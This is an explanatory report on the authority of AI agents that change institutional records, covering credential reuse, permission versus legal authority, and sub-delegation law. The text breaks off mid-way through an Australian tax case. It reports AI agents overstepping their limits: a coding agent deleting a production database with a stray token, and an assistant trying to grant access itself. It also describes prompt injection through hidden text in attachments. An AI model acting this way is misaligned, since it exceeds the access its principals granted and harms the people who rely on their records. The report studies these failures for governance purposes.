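# Authority and Authorization for AI Agents That Change Institutional Records

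## What does it mean to change a status in an institution's records?

A status-changing record is an entry that, under an institution's rules, changes what someone may do, must do or has a right to. A licensing board creates one when it renews a builder's licence, as does an insurer when it denies a claim or a drug manufacturer when it releases a batch of medicine for sale. Institutions used to complete these acts with a signature or stamp on paper, but now they often do so by changing a field in a system of record, the database they treat as the authoritative source for a fact or status. Inspectors, customers and other departments act on what they find there.

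Until recently, either a person made such a change or a program made it by following fixed rules that people had written. Now an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model, can also make it. The agent chooses its own steps and acts through tools, such as a connection for writing to a database. The chapter *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2018; current version 2026) mentions financial contracts and medical triage among the work that enterprises hand to such agents. It describes the software as then enacting an institutional arrangement, even where that arrangement only partly fits the surrounding law. An agent with write access to a licence register can technically renew a licence, but this access does not establish that it has the right to do so. The person who connected it may never have had that right.

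### Entries that report and entries that act

Suppose a builder moves house and tells the licensing board, and a clerk types in the new address. The entry records a change that already happened on the day of the move. If the clerk mistypes the street, letters go to the wrong address, but the builder still lives in the new house. A renewal is different because the licence often isn't renewed until somebody enters the renewal in the record.

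Archivists distinguish dispositive records from probative ones. InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records, defines a dispositive record in its glossary entry *dispositive record* as one whose purpose is to put an act into existence, with effects that the writing itself determines. The Society of American Archivists' entry *probative record* defines a probative record as one whose written form a legal system requires as proof of an earlier action. In *Document Acts*, the philosopher Barry Smith (2014) pairs documents with the things they create: a licence with a permission, a diploma with a qualification, a title deed with a property right. Documents can also end things, as a divorce decree ends a marriage and a notice of dismissal ends a job. Smith also stresses that documents, unlike speech, last. People who never met the author can inspect, amend or annul a document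 years later, and can rely on it in the meantime.

Many entries are partly reports and partly actions. A hospital triage score estimates how ill a patient is, but if the hospital's rule sends everyone above a certain score straight to a doctor, entering the score also determines who waits. Recording that a fee has arrived also renews a licence if the software renews it automatically on receipt. Even the builder's address can have such an effect if it determines which office has jurisdiction. The wording of a field is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and one has to look at the rules that attach consequences to it.

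The archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo would resist the contrast in its simple form. In *Information, Records, and the Philosophy of Speech Acts* (2017), he treats creating any record as a performance, and records as integral parts of the actions they represent. On this view, a clerk who enters an address is asserting it. That seems right, but asserting where a builder lives is still very different from deciding whether the builder may work, and an institution may reasonably let many more people enter addresses than make those decisions.

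### Searle: how an entry can make something so

In *Human Social Reality and Language* and several earlier books, the American philosopher John Searle gives the best-known explanation of how writing something down can change what a person may do. He draws on games such as chess, where moving a knight to a certain square puts the opposing king in check only because the rules make that move count as check. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern, and gives them the general form "X counts as Y in context C".

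In this way, X acquires a status function, which it can perform only because people collectively accept that it has the status. Unlike a pocket knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-euro note buys dinner because people accept it as money. Status functions carry what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and authorizations, which give people reasons to act regardless of their inclinations.

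The formula can also be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the right kind of promise counts as a contract. In a licence register, a changed value on a disk counts as the entry "renewed", the entry counts as a renewal, and the renewal entitles a builder to take on work for another year.

Searle traces all of this to one kind of speech act, the declaration, which makes something the case by representing it as being the case. A chair, for example, adjourns a meeting by announcing the adjournment. A declaration changes the world to match its content, as an order does when obeyed, and so also matches the world, as a true statement does. It needs no special verb; American banknotes carry a sentence stating that the note is legal tender, and Searle reads that sentence as making the note legal tender rather than reporting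 that it already was. A database value can presumably do the same. In Searle's example of a bank account, the bank keeps only magnetic traces on a disk, and changes in a customer's money "consist entirely in changes in the representation".

Yeo observes that a tax demand performs its act when it comes from someone entitled to issue it. Smith likewise holds that a document act succeeds only if the person who fills in the document has the authority to do so and suitable intentions, and acts in a suitable setting. On this account, authority is part of the C in the formula, as one of the conditions for an entry to have its institutional effect.

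### Smith's objection, and what a wrong entry does

Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debated whether a record can constitute the thing it records. Smith objected that Searle had confused records about a thing with the thing itself. He argued that a blip on a computer disk is not money, since no one can buy anything with it. The blip represents money, much as a deed records a property right and an IOU records a debt. Smith also imagined a Dutch painting that lies in a family's cellar for ninety years with no papers showing who owns it. When an investigation establishes the family's title, it also establishes that they owned the painting all along, so their ownership cannot have consisted in any document.

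In his harder case, someone kills a landowner, hides the body and fraudulently amends the registration documents so that nobody can easily contest the new title. "Then I count as the owner; but I am not the owner," Smith wrote. He also had real registers in mind. Between 1945 and 1949, old title entries in eastern German land registers were painted black or their pages removed, and the expropriating administration wrote in new titles. After reunification, the office handling property claims on the island of Rügen reported that up to twelve people were claiming the same real estate.

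Searle conceded that magnetic traces on a disk are, strictly speaking, representations of money and that his book had been mistaken to call them money. He did not change his position on the fraudulent owner. He replied that to say somebody is not really the owner is to appeal to preferred criteria for what counts as ownership, which ought to prevail over what people currently accept. His formula then applies again, this time to the criteria themselves. Judges and lawyers have to apply those criteria to a disputed house, and Searle denied that he had ever offered a method for doing so. His later remark about bank accounts can still fit his concession, because altering the trace alters how much money the customer has even though the trace is only a representation. The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris is much further from Smith's position. *Beyond Human* (2022) summarizes his theory as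 holding that no part of social reality exists outside inscriptions, though he counts memories in human brains as inscriptions.

The dispute matters most to an institution when an entry is wrong. Suppose a board renews the licence of a builder whose insurance has lapsed. If the entry itself creates the status, and the official who made it had the right to do so, the builder holds a licence that the board should not have given. The licence stays in force until someone with the necessary authority withdraws it, and changing the field to "refused" is a new decision about the builder. Now suppose the official refused the application and a clerk typed "renewed" by mistake. On Smith's view, the entry misrepresents a refusal that has already happened, so the builder has no renewed licence and the clerk can correct the field like a misspelt name.

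Each philosopher can be right about some registers, because institutions can set them up either way. Boer and Sileno distinguish declarative power, which turns somebody's belief into an institutional fact, from registering power, which records that fact in an artefact such as a database. A clerk who copies out a signed decision exercises only registering power, while an official who decides by choosing from a drop-down menu exercises both at once.

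The two accounts reach similar conclusions about an entry made by someone with no authority. For Searle, the entry lacks the required context, so it does not meet the criteria for a renewal, even if people take it to be one. For Smith, the builder counts as licensed but is not licensed. Neither account helps a homeowner who hires the builder in reliance on the register.

### An invented licensing office

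In this invented example, a statute allows the registrar of contractors to renew or refuse to renew a contractor's licence. The registrar's office keeps a database, its system of record, in which every application is marked "pending", "renewed" or "refused". The IT administrator who maintains the database can write to every table in it. When applications pile up, the administrator connects an AI agent through their own account. The agent opens each pending application, reads the insurance certificate and the history of complaints, and changes the value to "renewed" or "refused". The database log shows the administrator's user name beside each change. The registrar has heard that some automation is running but has not signed anything.

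A clerk's entry could represent a decision by the registrar, but no person decides on an application before the agent writes to the database. Either the agent's entry is itself the renewal, or the contractor has no renewal and the register misleads everyone who consults it. The answer depends on authority, which the database does not record.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
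| Authority | The right, under law or an institution's rules, to make a given decision | The registrar has it, by statute |
| Permission | What a computer system will technically let an account do, whether or not its user has authority to do it | The administrator's account can change any application |
| Authorization | The explicit act or document that gives an agent authority and sets its limits | None exists |
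| Access check | A system's test of whether to carry out a request | The database tests whether the administrator's account can write to the table |
| Principal | The person or body on whose behalf an agent acts | Presumably the registrar, who never asked for the agent |
| Configurer | The person who connects an agent to a system and sets up its credentials | The IT administrator |

### Authority without permission, permission without authority

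Lawyers understand authority through the wider concept of legal power. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, defines a legal power as the ability to perform acts that change the legal status of oneself or others. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated such powers from duties and claims in 1913. This separation means that a forbidden act can still take effect. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, by Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, cites the canon law on priests who leave the priesthood, who keep their sacramental powers but may no longer use them. Computer systems tend to lose this distinction. The same paper points out that in the access rules of common databases and web servers, granting permission for an action and conferring the power to perform it are one operation.

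Power and ability can each exist without the other. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who leaves goods with a broker and empowers the broker by contract to sell them. In the paper's simplified version of the law, the broker loses this power on going bankrupt. A broker who goes bankrupt before selling the goods is still able to sell them but no longer has the power to. If the broker sells the goods while solvent, the contract still gives the broker the power to sell, but there is nothing left to sell. The same situations arise every week in offices. A new registrar whose login does not work yet has authority but lacks permission, while a database administrator has permission to change records that they have no authority to change.

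Marino and colleagues build a formal model around these cases that tracks which actions each party can perform at a given moment and, separately, which powers and duties each party holds. They call a state legitimate when every action that someone can perform falls under a power that person holds, a condition the bankrupt broker violates. They call a state grounded when everyone who holds a power or duty could still eventually exercise or discharge it through some action. The broker with an empty shelf violates this second condition.

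Marino and colleagues then prove that the two faults need different remedies if the remedy must remove something rather than add it. An institution can retire a leftover power by changing its rules. It cannot remove an unsupported ability that way, because in the model rule changes don't affect what anyone is able to do; somebody has to change the process. In the licensing office, the agent would still be able to renew licences after a memo forbade it. The registrar could instead sign a document approving what the agent already does. Marino and colleagues set that kind of repair aside unless it has an independent justification, since it may merely accommodate a design fault. Their model also leaves open whether an act without power achieves its intended effect, which for a public office is a question of public law.

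*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between what an agent can technically do, its assigned role, and the ceiling its principal has declared on its authority. Neither capability nor role raises that ceiling. Telling an agent that it is a licensing officer therefore gives it no authority to renew licences. Telling it to leave difficult cases alone may well influence its behaviour, but does not set an enforceable limit.

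Tighter technical controls reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses OpenShell, software that confines an agent to the files, network destinations and credentials that the deploying organisation has listed. An agent that stays within that list can still exceed the legal authority its principal granted. When a staff member widens the agent's access by approving a request in the messaging service Slack, the platform keeps no record of any legal instrument that entitled them to do so.

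This makes the configurer's choices important. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from Max Weber's observation that the formal right to give a command does not guarantee obedience. It argues that AI agents move the most consequential gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who design and configure them, often without much scrutiny. In one sense, the administrator in the invented office was only choosing which account to use for a connection, but the inherited credentials let the agent change every application in the register.

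## How do AI agents come to hold power over records that nobody explicitly gave them?

An agent cannot change a record until the system of record accepts its credentials. These may be a password, a signed-in browser session or a token, which is a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. Somebody has to supply them, and it is usually quickest to reuse existing ones. The agent can then do whatever the account they belong to can do. In the invented licensing office, the administrator wanted to clear a backlog, but the connection also let the agent refuse a builder's licence, without anyone having to decide that it should have that power.

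Agents usually reuse the credentials of a user, the person who configured them, a service account that several programs share, or another agent. The name in the log depends on whose credentials the agent used, and in some cases the log contains no trace of the agent.

### Borrowing a user's session

Suppose a clerk at the licensing office signs in to the register and asks an AI assistant in the browser to tidy up a builder's file. The assistant clicks and types inside the clerk's session. The register has already checked the clerk's account, so it applies the clerk's permissions to the assistant's requests and makes the changes. Its log records the clerk's name and the time, just as it would if the clerk had typed every entry. This is impersonation, because nothing in the requests distinguishes the assistant from the clerk.

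In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, discusses how a sign-in establishes who is asking and a request establishes what that person wants, but neither settles what the agent may do on their behalf. A clerk with the right to renew licences might ask an assistant only to tidy a file. If the assistant also enters a renewal, the log will attribute to the clerk a decision the clerk never made, and the clerk will have little evidence to disprove it. Some token standards let an agent act for a user under its own name, so that the log can record both identities, but the system of record has to support those standards.

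### Running on the configurer's account

The administrator in the licensing office did this by creating a token under their own account and pasting it into the agent's settings. Like the account, the token works on every table, including those unrelated to applications.

The agent opens a pending application, reads the insurance certificate, concludes that the cover has lapsed and sends a command to change "pending" to "refused". The administrator's account passes the access check, so the database commits the change and logs the administrator's user name, the old and new values, and the time.

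Neither the registrar nor the agent appears in that line. If the builder complains six months later, an investigator who reads the log will conclude that an IT administrator personally refused the licence. The administrator will reply that the agent did it. The investigator can't tell from the log who did, because the administrator also repairs entries in the same table by hand, and those repairs look the same as the agent's changes.

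The arrangement can also outlast the person who set it up. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time", and mention agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They write mainly about AI laboratories, but the same could easily happen in the licensing office. If the administrator changes jobs and a colleague leaves the old account open so that nothing breaks, the agent will keep refusing licences in the former administrator's name.

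PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental firms, lost its live data through a credential of this kind in April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a coding agent that ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data, using a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, and a single call removed the live database in nine seconds. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

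Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main point that the request was authenticated and that Railway's interface carried it out as it would a command from a person or an automated script. Railway later recovered all the data, which Crane did not know when he wrote, and introduced a 48-hour period in which customers can undo such deletions.

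In both men's accounts, a person created a token for one job and the system accepted it for another, but they disagree about whether Crane could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively unrestricted. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that the creation steps didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "narrow". Project tokens limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit which operations it could perform.

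Crane also published the agent's written explanation, which lists the safety rules it had broken, and called it a confession. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. According to Crane, both the project's instructions and Cursor's own prohibited destructive commands, but neither limited what the token could do.

### Sharing a service account

Institutions often give software its own login. This is better than using an administrator's account because the log at least shows that software made the change. The advantage is smaller when several programs share the login. Suppose the licensing office runs separate agents for renewals, complaints and address changes through one service account. The register cannot set different limits for the three, so the address agent can also renew licences. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly notes that service accounts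 identify a workload and not an intent, and here the log shows the same name beside every change.

Vuppala describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for permission to view a dashboard. If the assistant runs on a shared administrator account, it can grant her request itself, and the grant looks legitimate because an administrator account made it. When someone later asks why Emily can see the data, the log shows only a service account, not who requested the access or who, if anyone, approved it.

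He had seen an agent attempt much the same thing. His team was testing an assistant that was meant to file access requests for other people to approve. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. This single anecdote from a test doesn't show how often agents behave this way. But the attempt would have succeeded from a shared account with wide permissions and failed from one that could only file requests.

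### Receiving access from another agent

Agents also pass work to other agents. The O'Reilly article points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, builds on a pattern in which a person clicks "Allow" and one program receives a token. The pattern does not cover cases where that program gives part of the task to a second agent, which gives part of it to a third. Each later agent either reuses the original token, which gives it more access than its part of the task needs, or has no token of its own, which leaves its part untracked.

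In the article's example, a finance assistant has permission to read a database of customer transactions. It asks a summarising agent to condense the recent ones, which gives that agent access to customer records even though no policy granted it. The article calls this a ghost permission.

In the licensing register, the name in the log depends on which credential the records agent uses. If the renewals agent tells a records agent to "update the file" and passes on its token, the log will again show the administrator. If the records agent has its own login, the log will show that agent, which only carried out the change, and omit the renewals agent, which chose between "renewed" and "refused". An investigator then cannot trace the entry to the decision behind it. The article's author is developing a protocol to fill this gap and so has some reason to emphasise it, but researchers who measured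 agent systems directly found a related problem.

### What an agent's settings actually restrict

An institution can try to control this through the settings that agent products offer, such as a mode that asks for approval or one that only makes plans. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested how well such settings match what the agents can bring about. They define authority as power that a system grants, so they measured something closer to what this report calls permission.

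The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of credentials. For each outcome, they identified the smallest groups of participants that could bring it about. A participant could be the main assistant, the human user, a second AI model that reviews requests, or an agent that the assistant starts. They then applied the list to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI.

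Someone who turns on Codex's Full Access setting to avoid approval prompts adds little to what the assistant can do but removes the need for a reviewer. In the two modes that require approval, Codex could already reach 597 of the 599 outcomes, but 279 of those needed both the assistant and a reviewer. Under Full Access, the assistant could bring about all 599 alone. In one of the two approval modes, the reviewer is another AI model, so even a required review need not involve a person.

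OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from editing files in the ordinary way, but the agent can still change them from the command line and pass work to other agents. It can therefore reach the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in building mode, each without anyone's help. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76, a difference that an administrator could not have learned from the names of the modes.

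Chen and colleagues also scored each participant. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two, and the score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the Codex mode where the user approves requests, the assistant could bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user:

(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.764

Agents that the assistant starts have the same score. Each can exercise the same power as the assistant without another's agreement. Chen and colleagues call this replication, as opposed to separation, where nothing can happen unless the added participant takes part. An office that adds a second agent as a safeguard could easily get replication by mistake.

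These results concern coding tools, and they show what could happen rather than how often it does. But the method would also apply to a licence register. In the invented office, the agent could renew or refuse any application without the registrar's participation.

### How common this is

Published figures offer only indirect evidence of how this happens. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026) reports findings from IBM's annual study of data breaches. IBM sponsors the study and sells security products that address the problems it covers. The share of organisations that required IT approval before anyone deployed an AI tool fell from 45% to 38% in a year. AI that staff used without approval played a part in 43% of AI-related breaches, up from 20%. Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem* cites a 2026 study by Keeper Security, which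 sells software for managing passwords and privileged accounts. In that study, 41% of German companies named weak oversight of AI-driven access and automation as their largest AI security gap.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data-security company Cyera, which sells a product for supervising agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved.

None of these figures measures how many agents can change institutional records without anyone's approval. IBM's figures cover AI tools of every kind, most of which probably never write to a register. Keeper asked companies what worried them. Cyera's count can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The figures do make it plausible that many real offices resemble the invented licensing office, though all three companies would benefit if readers believed that.

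### The confused deputy

An agent with someone else's permissions can also end up using them for the wrong person. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and described as nearly true.

Hardy had worked with Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use. Tymshare's staff let it save them by giving it permission to write files in its home directory, which happened to hold the company's billing information too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because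 the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

The customer had no permission to touch the billing file, which the compiler had no reason to use. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who had installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. He considered having the compiler inspect the file names it received, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write to the billing file's directory, which also contained other sensitive files. Tymshare then modified the system so that a program could choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify one object and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer could give the compiler only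 the access that the customer already had.

An agent on the administrator's account is in the same position as the compiler, but it is easier to misuse because it may treat any text it reads as an instruction. The compiler accepted only a file name from its customers. A builder who has no permission to write to the licence register can still upload an insurance certificate that contains the sentence "the board has already approved this renewal". The agent that reads the certificate can write to every application, so it may record the renewal as approved.

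### How an instruction gains standing between agents

The problem gets harder to notice when the text passes through several agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an Indian state revenue department uses three agents to handle grievances about land records. The first agent reads each grievance and its attachments. The second looks up the land record and drafts a response. The third updates the record's status, refunds small fees and sends the notice. An official is nominally in charge of all three.

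One grievance arrives with a scanned attachment containing text that the model can read but a person looking at the image would not see. The text states that the department has settled the matter in the citizen's favour, and it orders a refund and the closure of the file. The three agents then process the grievance without any component malfunctioning. The first summarises the attachment accurately. The second treats the summary as part of the file, drafts a closure and asks for the refund. The third, which has the tool for issuing refunds, receives a routine request from the agent that normally sends it work.

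Darapaneni and colleagues say the instruction acquires the "apparent authority" of each agent it passes through, a phrase with a separate meaning in agency law. They count two confused deputies in a row, since the second agent requests the refund because of an instruction in an attachment, and the third complies because the second asked. Much of the harm comes from the summary, which turns a claim about a settlement in a citizen's attachment into a statement in the department's own file, with nothing to mark where it came from.

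An ordinary log in the land-record system would show that the third agent changed the status, and perhaps that the second requested it. Somebody would have to reconstruct the whole exchange to find the attachment. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore want every message between agents to be labeled with the source of the instruction, and no agent to receive wider permissions than the one before it. They also warn that if the first agent stores a planted sentence in memory as something it has learned, for instance that refunds of a certain type need no review, the sentence can affect every later grievance of that type.

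They illustrate the effect of long chains with a simple model. Let ε be the probability that, at any one handoff, an agent requests more than the sender had a right to pass on, and let k be the number of handoffs. If nothing checks these requests, the probability that the final action falls outside the original authority is

P = 1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 8%, the result is 8% for one handoff, 22.1% for three and 48.7% for eight. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the 8% for illustration, so these are not estimates of how often real agents exceed their authority. The formula also assumes that handoffs go wrong independently of one another, which would not hold if an attacker wrote the text at the start of the chain. Still, the formula gives an institution a reason to keep chains short.

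### Does authority pass with the credential?

An AI agent that receives a credential also receives its permissions, because an ordinary access check tests little besides the credential. The agent's authority depends on law and on the institution's rules, which the credential doesn't contain.

*The Authority Resolution Framework*, by the independent researcher Parviz Shariff, gives the most explicit argument that an agent's authority is "traceable to but distinct from the authority of whoever configured it". On this view, somebody has to specify the agent's authority separately, using six elements.

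| Element | What it specifies | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The role or agent that holds the authority | The agent, although the log names the administrator |
| Action | The act that the actor may or must perform | Renew or refuse |
| Object | The thing the action affects, which must be the same thing in every system and in the world | A contractor's application |
| Domain-context | The limits within which the authority holds | Contractor licensing under the statute |
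| Justification-chain | The traceable basis for the authority, such as a law, a policy or an act of delegation | Runs from the statute to the registrar and stops there |
| DNA-coefficient | A measure of the gap between documented authority and actual practice | Presumably large, since the documents name the registrar and the agent makes the entries |

The fifth element matters most here because no document or decision links the registrar to the agent. On this framework, the agent therefore has no authority to decide applications, however reliable its entries are. Shariff would also have the office ask who sets the agent's objective, who limits its actions and who controls the data it checks to see whether it may act. In the licensing office, the administrator probably does all three, and no one outside IT has looked at the resulting setup.

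The last element addresses the opposite problem, where the documents are correct but practice no longer matches them. In Shariff's main example, a company's policy lets a regional director approve large discounts. The director is new, but sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous director, who is also still named in the software's permissions. An agent that relied on those permissions would turn away the new director, who has the authority.

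Nobody has tested the framework. Shariff has planned a pilot but not run it, and the example of the discounts is invented. Separating the agent's authority from the configurer's is also a modelling choice, which he takes from earlier work on how to describe organisations, and a sceptic could choose a different model.

The sceptic's best argument is that approving an integration implies consent to its ordinary uses. Offices depend on such consent. A finance director who approves a payroll program doesn't sign each salary payment, and no one thinks the payments lack authority. Hardy himself wrote that a user who runs a program "yields his authority" to it. By this argument, a person who connects an agent to a register, knowing it can write there, has agreed to let it write.

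Amazon took a similar line after a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. Anonymous employees said that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and recreated an environment, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Gizmodo. Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but in this case it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the disruption to a misconfigured role and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take and that by default it asks before acting. If Amazon is right, the person who chooses the settings is responsible for what they allow, and agents raise no special question.

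The consent argument fails in the invented office because the administrator never had the right to renew licences, and so could not give it to the agent. This would be true even if the administrator had consented with full knowledge of everything the agent would do. Implied consent can only help if the person who approved the connection had authority over the decision. The registrar has that authority, but has only heard that some automation is running.

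Suppose instead that the registrar had personally approved an assistant "to help with applications". The registrar has surely agreed to let it read insurance certificates and flag the missing ones. It is less clear that this covers renewals, and much less clear that it covers refusing someone permission to work. The payroll comparison is weaker here because a payroll program follows fixed rules, so the finance director can find out its ordinary uses beforehand, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. Vuppala's assistant was there to file requests and tried to grant access instead. Crane created a token for managing domains, and an agent used it to delete a database. In both cases, implied consent would cover the job the person had in mind, but not what the agent did or attempted.

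Amazon's explanation fits this reading. Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The system therefore allowed the engineer to do more than Amazon had intended, even if Amazon is right that AI did not cause the disruption.

The framework may also have the opposite weakness of requiring too much. Shariff would treat a DNA-coefficient as valid only after people from the business, technical and governance sides had each confirmed it. He expects that most companies now deploying agents have at best written down who holds authority, without checking whether practice matches. A clerk who has stamped renewals for twenty years on an unwritten understanding with the registrar would also have an incomplete justification-chain, yet most people would say that the clerk has the registrar's authority through implied consent.

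The two positions are compatible once it is clear who gave the approval and for what. A credential alone never gives authority. Someone who holds authority can confer it without a formal document, but only for uses they could reasonably have foreseen when they approved the connection. This informal approval is often enough for software with one fixed function, but it covers less of what an agent does as the agent's range of possible actions grows. An institution that relies on it will have to work out what the approver had in mind, usually after somebody has complained. The registrar could avoid this by signing a document that lets the agent decide applications, if the statute allows a registrar to delegate that decision to software.

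## Can software lawfully exercise a public official's power to decide?

Suppose the registrar signs that document. The licensing statute, like most statutes, never mentions software, so whether the signature has any legal effect depends on older rules about when an official may hand a decision to someone else. Judges and government lawyers in Britain, Australia and Canada have begun to apply those rules to automated systems. So far, they offer little support for letting software alone decide a matter that calls for judgement, unless legislation permits it.

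### The rule against sub-delegation

A legislature that gives a power to a particular official expects that official to exercise it. Lawyers often state this rule in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. The registrar is a delegate because the legislature gave the power to the registrar, not to the IT department. In *AI and Public Law*, an address to government lawyers, Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, connects the rule with accountability (Sales, 2025). If someone else takes the decision, the designated person hasn't really taken it and may also escape responsibility for it.

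An official can break this rule while still signing every decision. One of his examples is a Home Secretary who rubber-stamped other people's advice. Officials may take advice, but the adviser must not dictate the result.

The rule is a presumption, and a legislature can displace it. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, by the law firm Torkin Manes, describes the Canadian version, which covers decisions that involve significant discretion or independent judgement but not purely administrative tasks. A statute can allow sub-delegation expressly or by implication. Even then, a court may ask whether standards and rules constrained whoever received the power. Under this version of the rule, the registrar could let an agent check that every application has an insurance certificate attached. A document containing only the instruction to "decide applications" would probably be improper even under a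 statute that allowed delegation, because it would give the agent no criteria.

### Why Carltona may not extend to software

Ministers could not personally take every decision that statutes assign to them. Under the Carltona principle in English law, a properly authorised official in a department can therefore usually exercise the minister's powers. The principle is named after a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory, in which the Court of Appeal held that an official's decision counted as the responsible minister's own. This means the power is not, strictly speaking, delegated to the official, and the minister answers to Parliament for the decision.

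Sales warns against assuming that Carltona allows an AI agent to be treated as another member of the department, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person also covers an automated system. One of his reasons is accountability, since automation can obscure who effectively took the decision. The other is that legislators often gave no thought to automated decisions even when they passed modern statutes, and gave them none in statutes more than a few years old. A court interpreting "the registrar may delegate to an officer" therefore has little evidence that the legislature meant "officer" to include a program.

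English courts do, however, treat an Act as "always speaking", which lets them apply its words to circumstances that Parliament did not foresee. A judge might use that doctrine to read "officer" as including software. That would be harder than deciding that an old word for a document includes an email, particularly if the role was given to a person so that someone would be answerable.

Sales was giving a lecture, not a judgment, and he left room for a court to disagree. He advised public bodies to ask first whether they have the legal power to decide in this way. This may matter little when an official decides with help from AI, but it matters much more when the system decides alone or under a supervisor who takes no part in individual cases. The invented registrar may have a further difficulty, because Carltona developed around ministers and their departments. An official outside that structure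 may be unable to rely on it even for a human clerk.

### Why discretion is harder to automate

Even if the statute let the registrar use an agent, the registrar would still have to avoid "fettering" the discretion, or committing to a fixed rule in advance and refusing to consider exceptions. The office may adopt a policy of refusing any builder whose insurance lapsed for more than thirty days, but it must still listen to a builder whose cover lapsed because the insurer went bankrupt. A program that only checks whether two dates are more than thirty days apart cannot take that explanation into account.

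For this reason, Sales thinks courts may find automated systems unsuitable where officials need to exercise discretion case by case. He suggests that running one without oversight by the person who holds the power may be unlawful. AI might then serve only as an aid, for instance by flagging applications that a person should examine closely. He also points out that courts increasingly value policies that officials apply consistently, and that people sometimes have a right to a decision under the published policy. Software could help officials apply a policy consistently, as long as somebody can still make an exception.

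A rule-bound decision avoids most of these problems. If a statute required the registrar to renew every licence on receipt of a fee and a valid certificate, the registrar would have no discretion to fetter, and the main question would be whether the program applied the rule correctly.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, makes the same distinction between objective criteria and the exercise of judgement in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). Its examples of judgement include deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person, whether they have appropriate qualifications, and whether to grant them a licence. Much of the registrar's work would therefore involve judgement, the harder case.

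The objection about fettering can be weaker for an agent built on a language model, which can read the builder's letter about the bankrupt insurer and make an exception. Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria uniformly. That is a good description of a decision tree, but an AI agent may well be less rigid than a clerk with a checklist. However, the better an agent weighs individual circumstances, the more clearly it exercises the discretion that the legislature gave to the registrar, which strengthens the objection about delegation.

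### Pintarich: did anybody decide?

An Australian tax case depended on whether a decision had been made. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer who handled the request, spoke to Pintarich about paying a lump sum. Celantano then typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter that he did not read.

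The letter said the office would accept a payment of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter was itself a decision to cancel the rest, and that the office could not decide the same matter twice.

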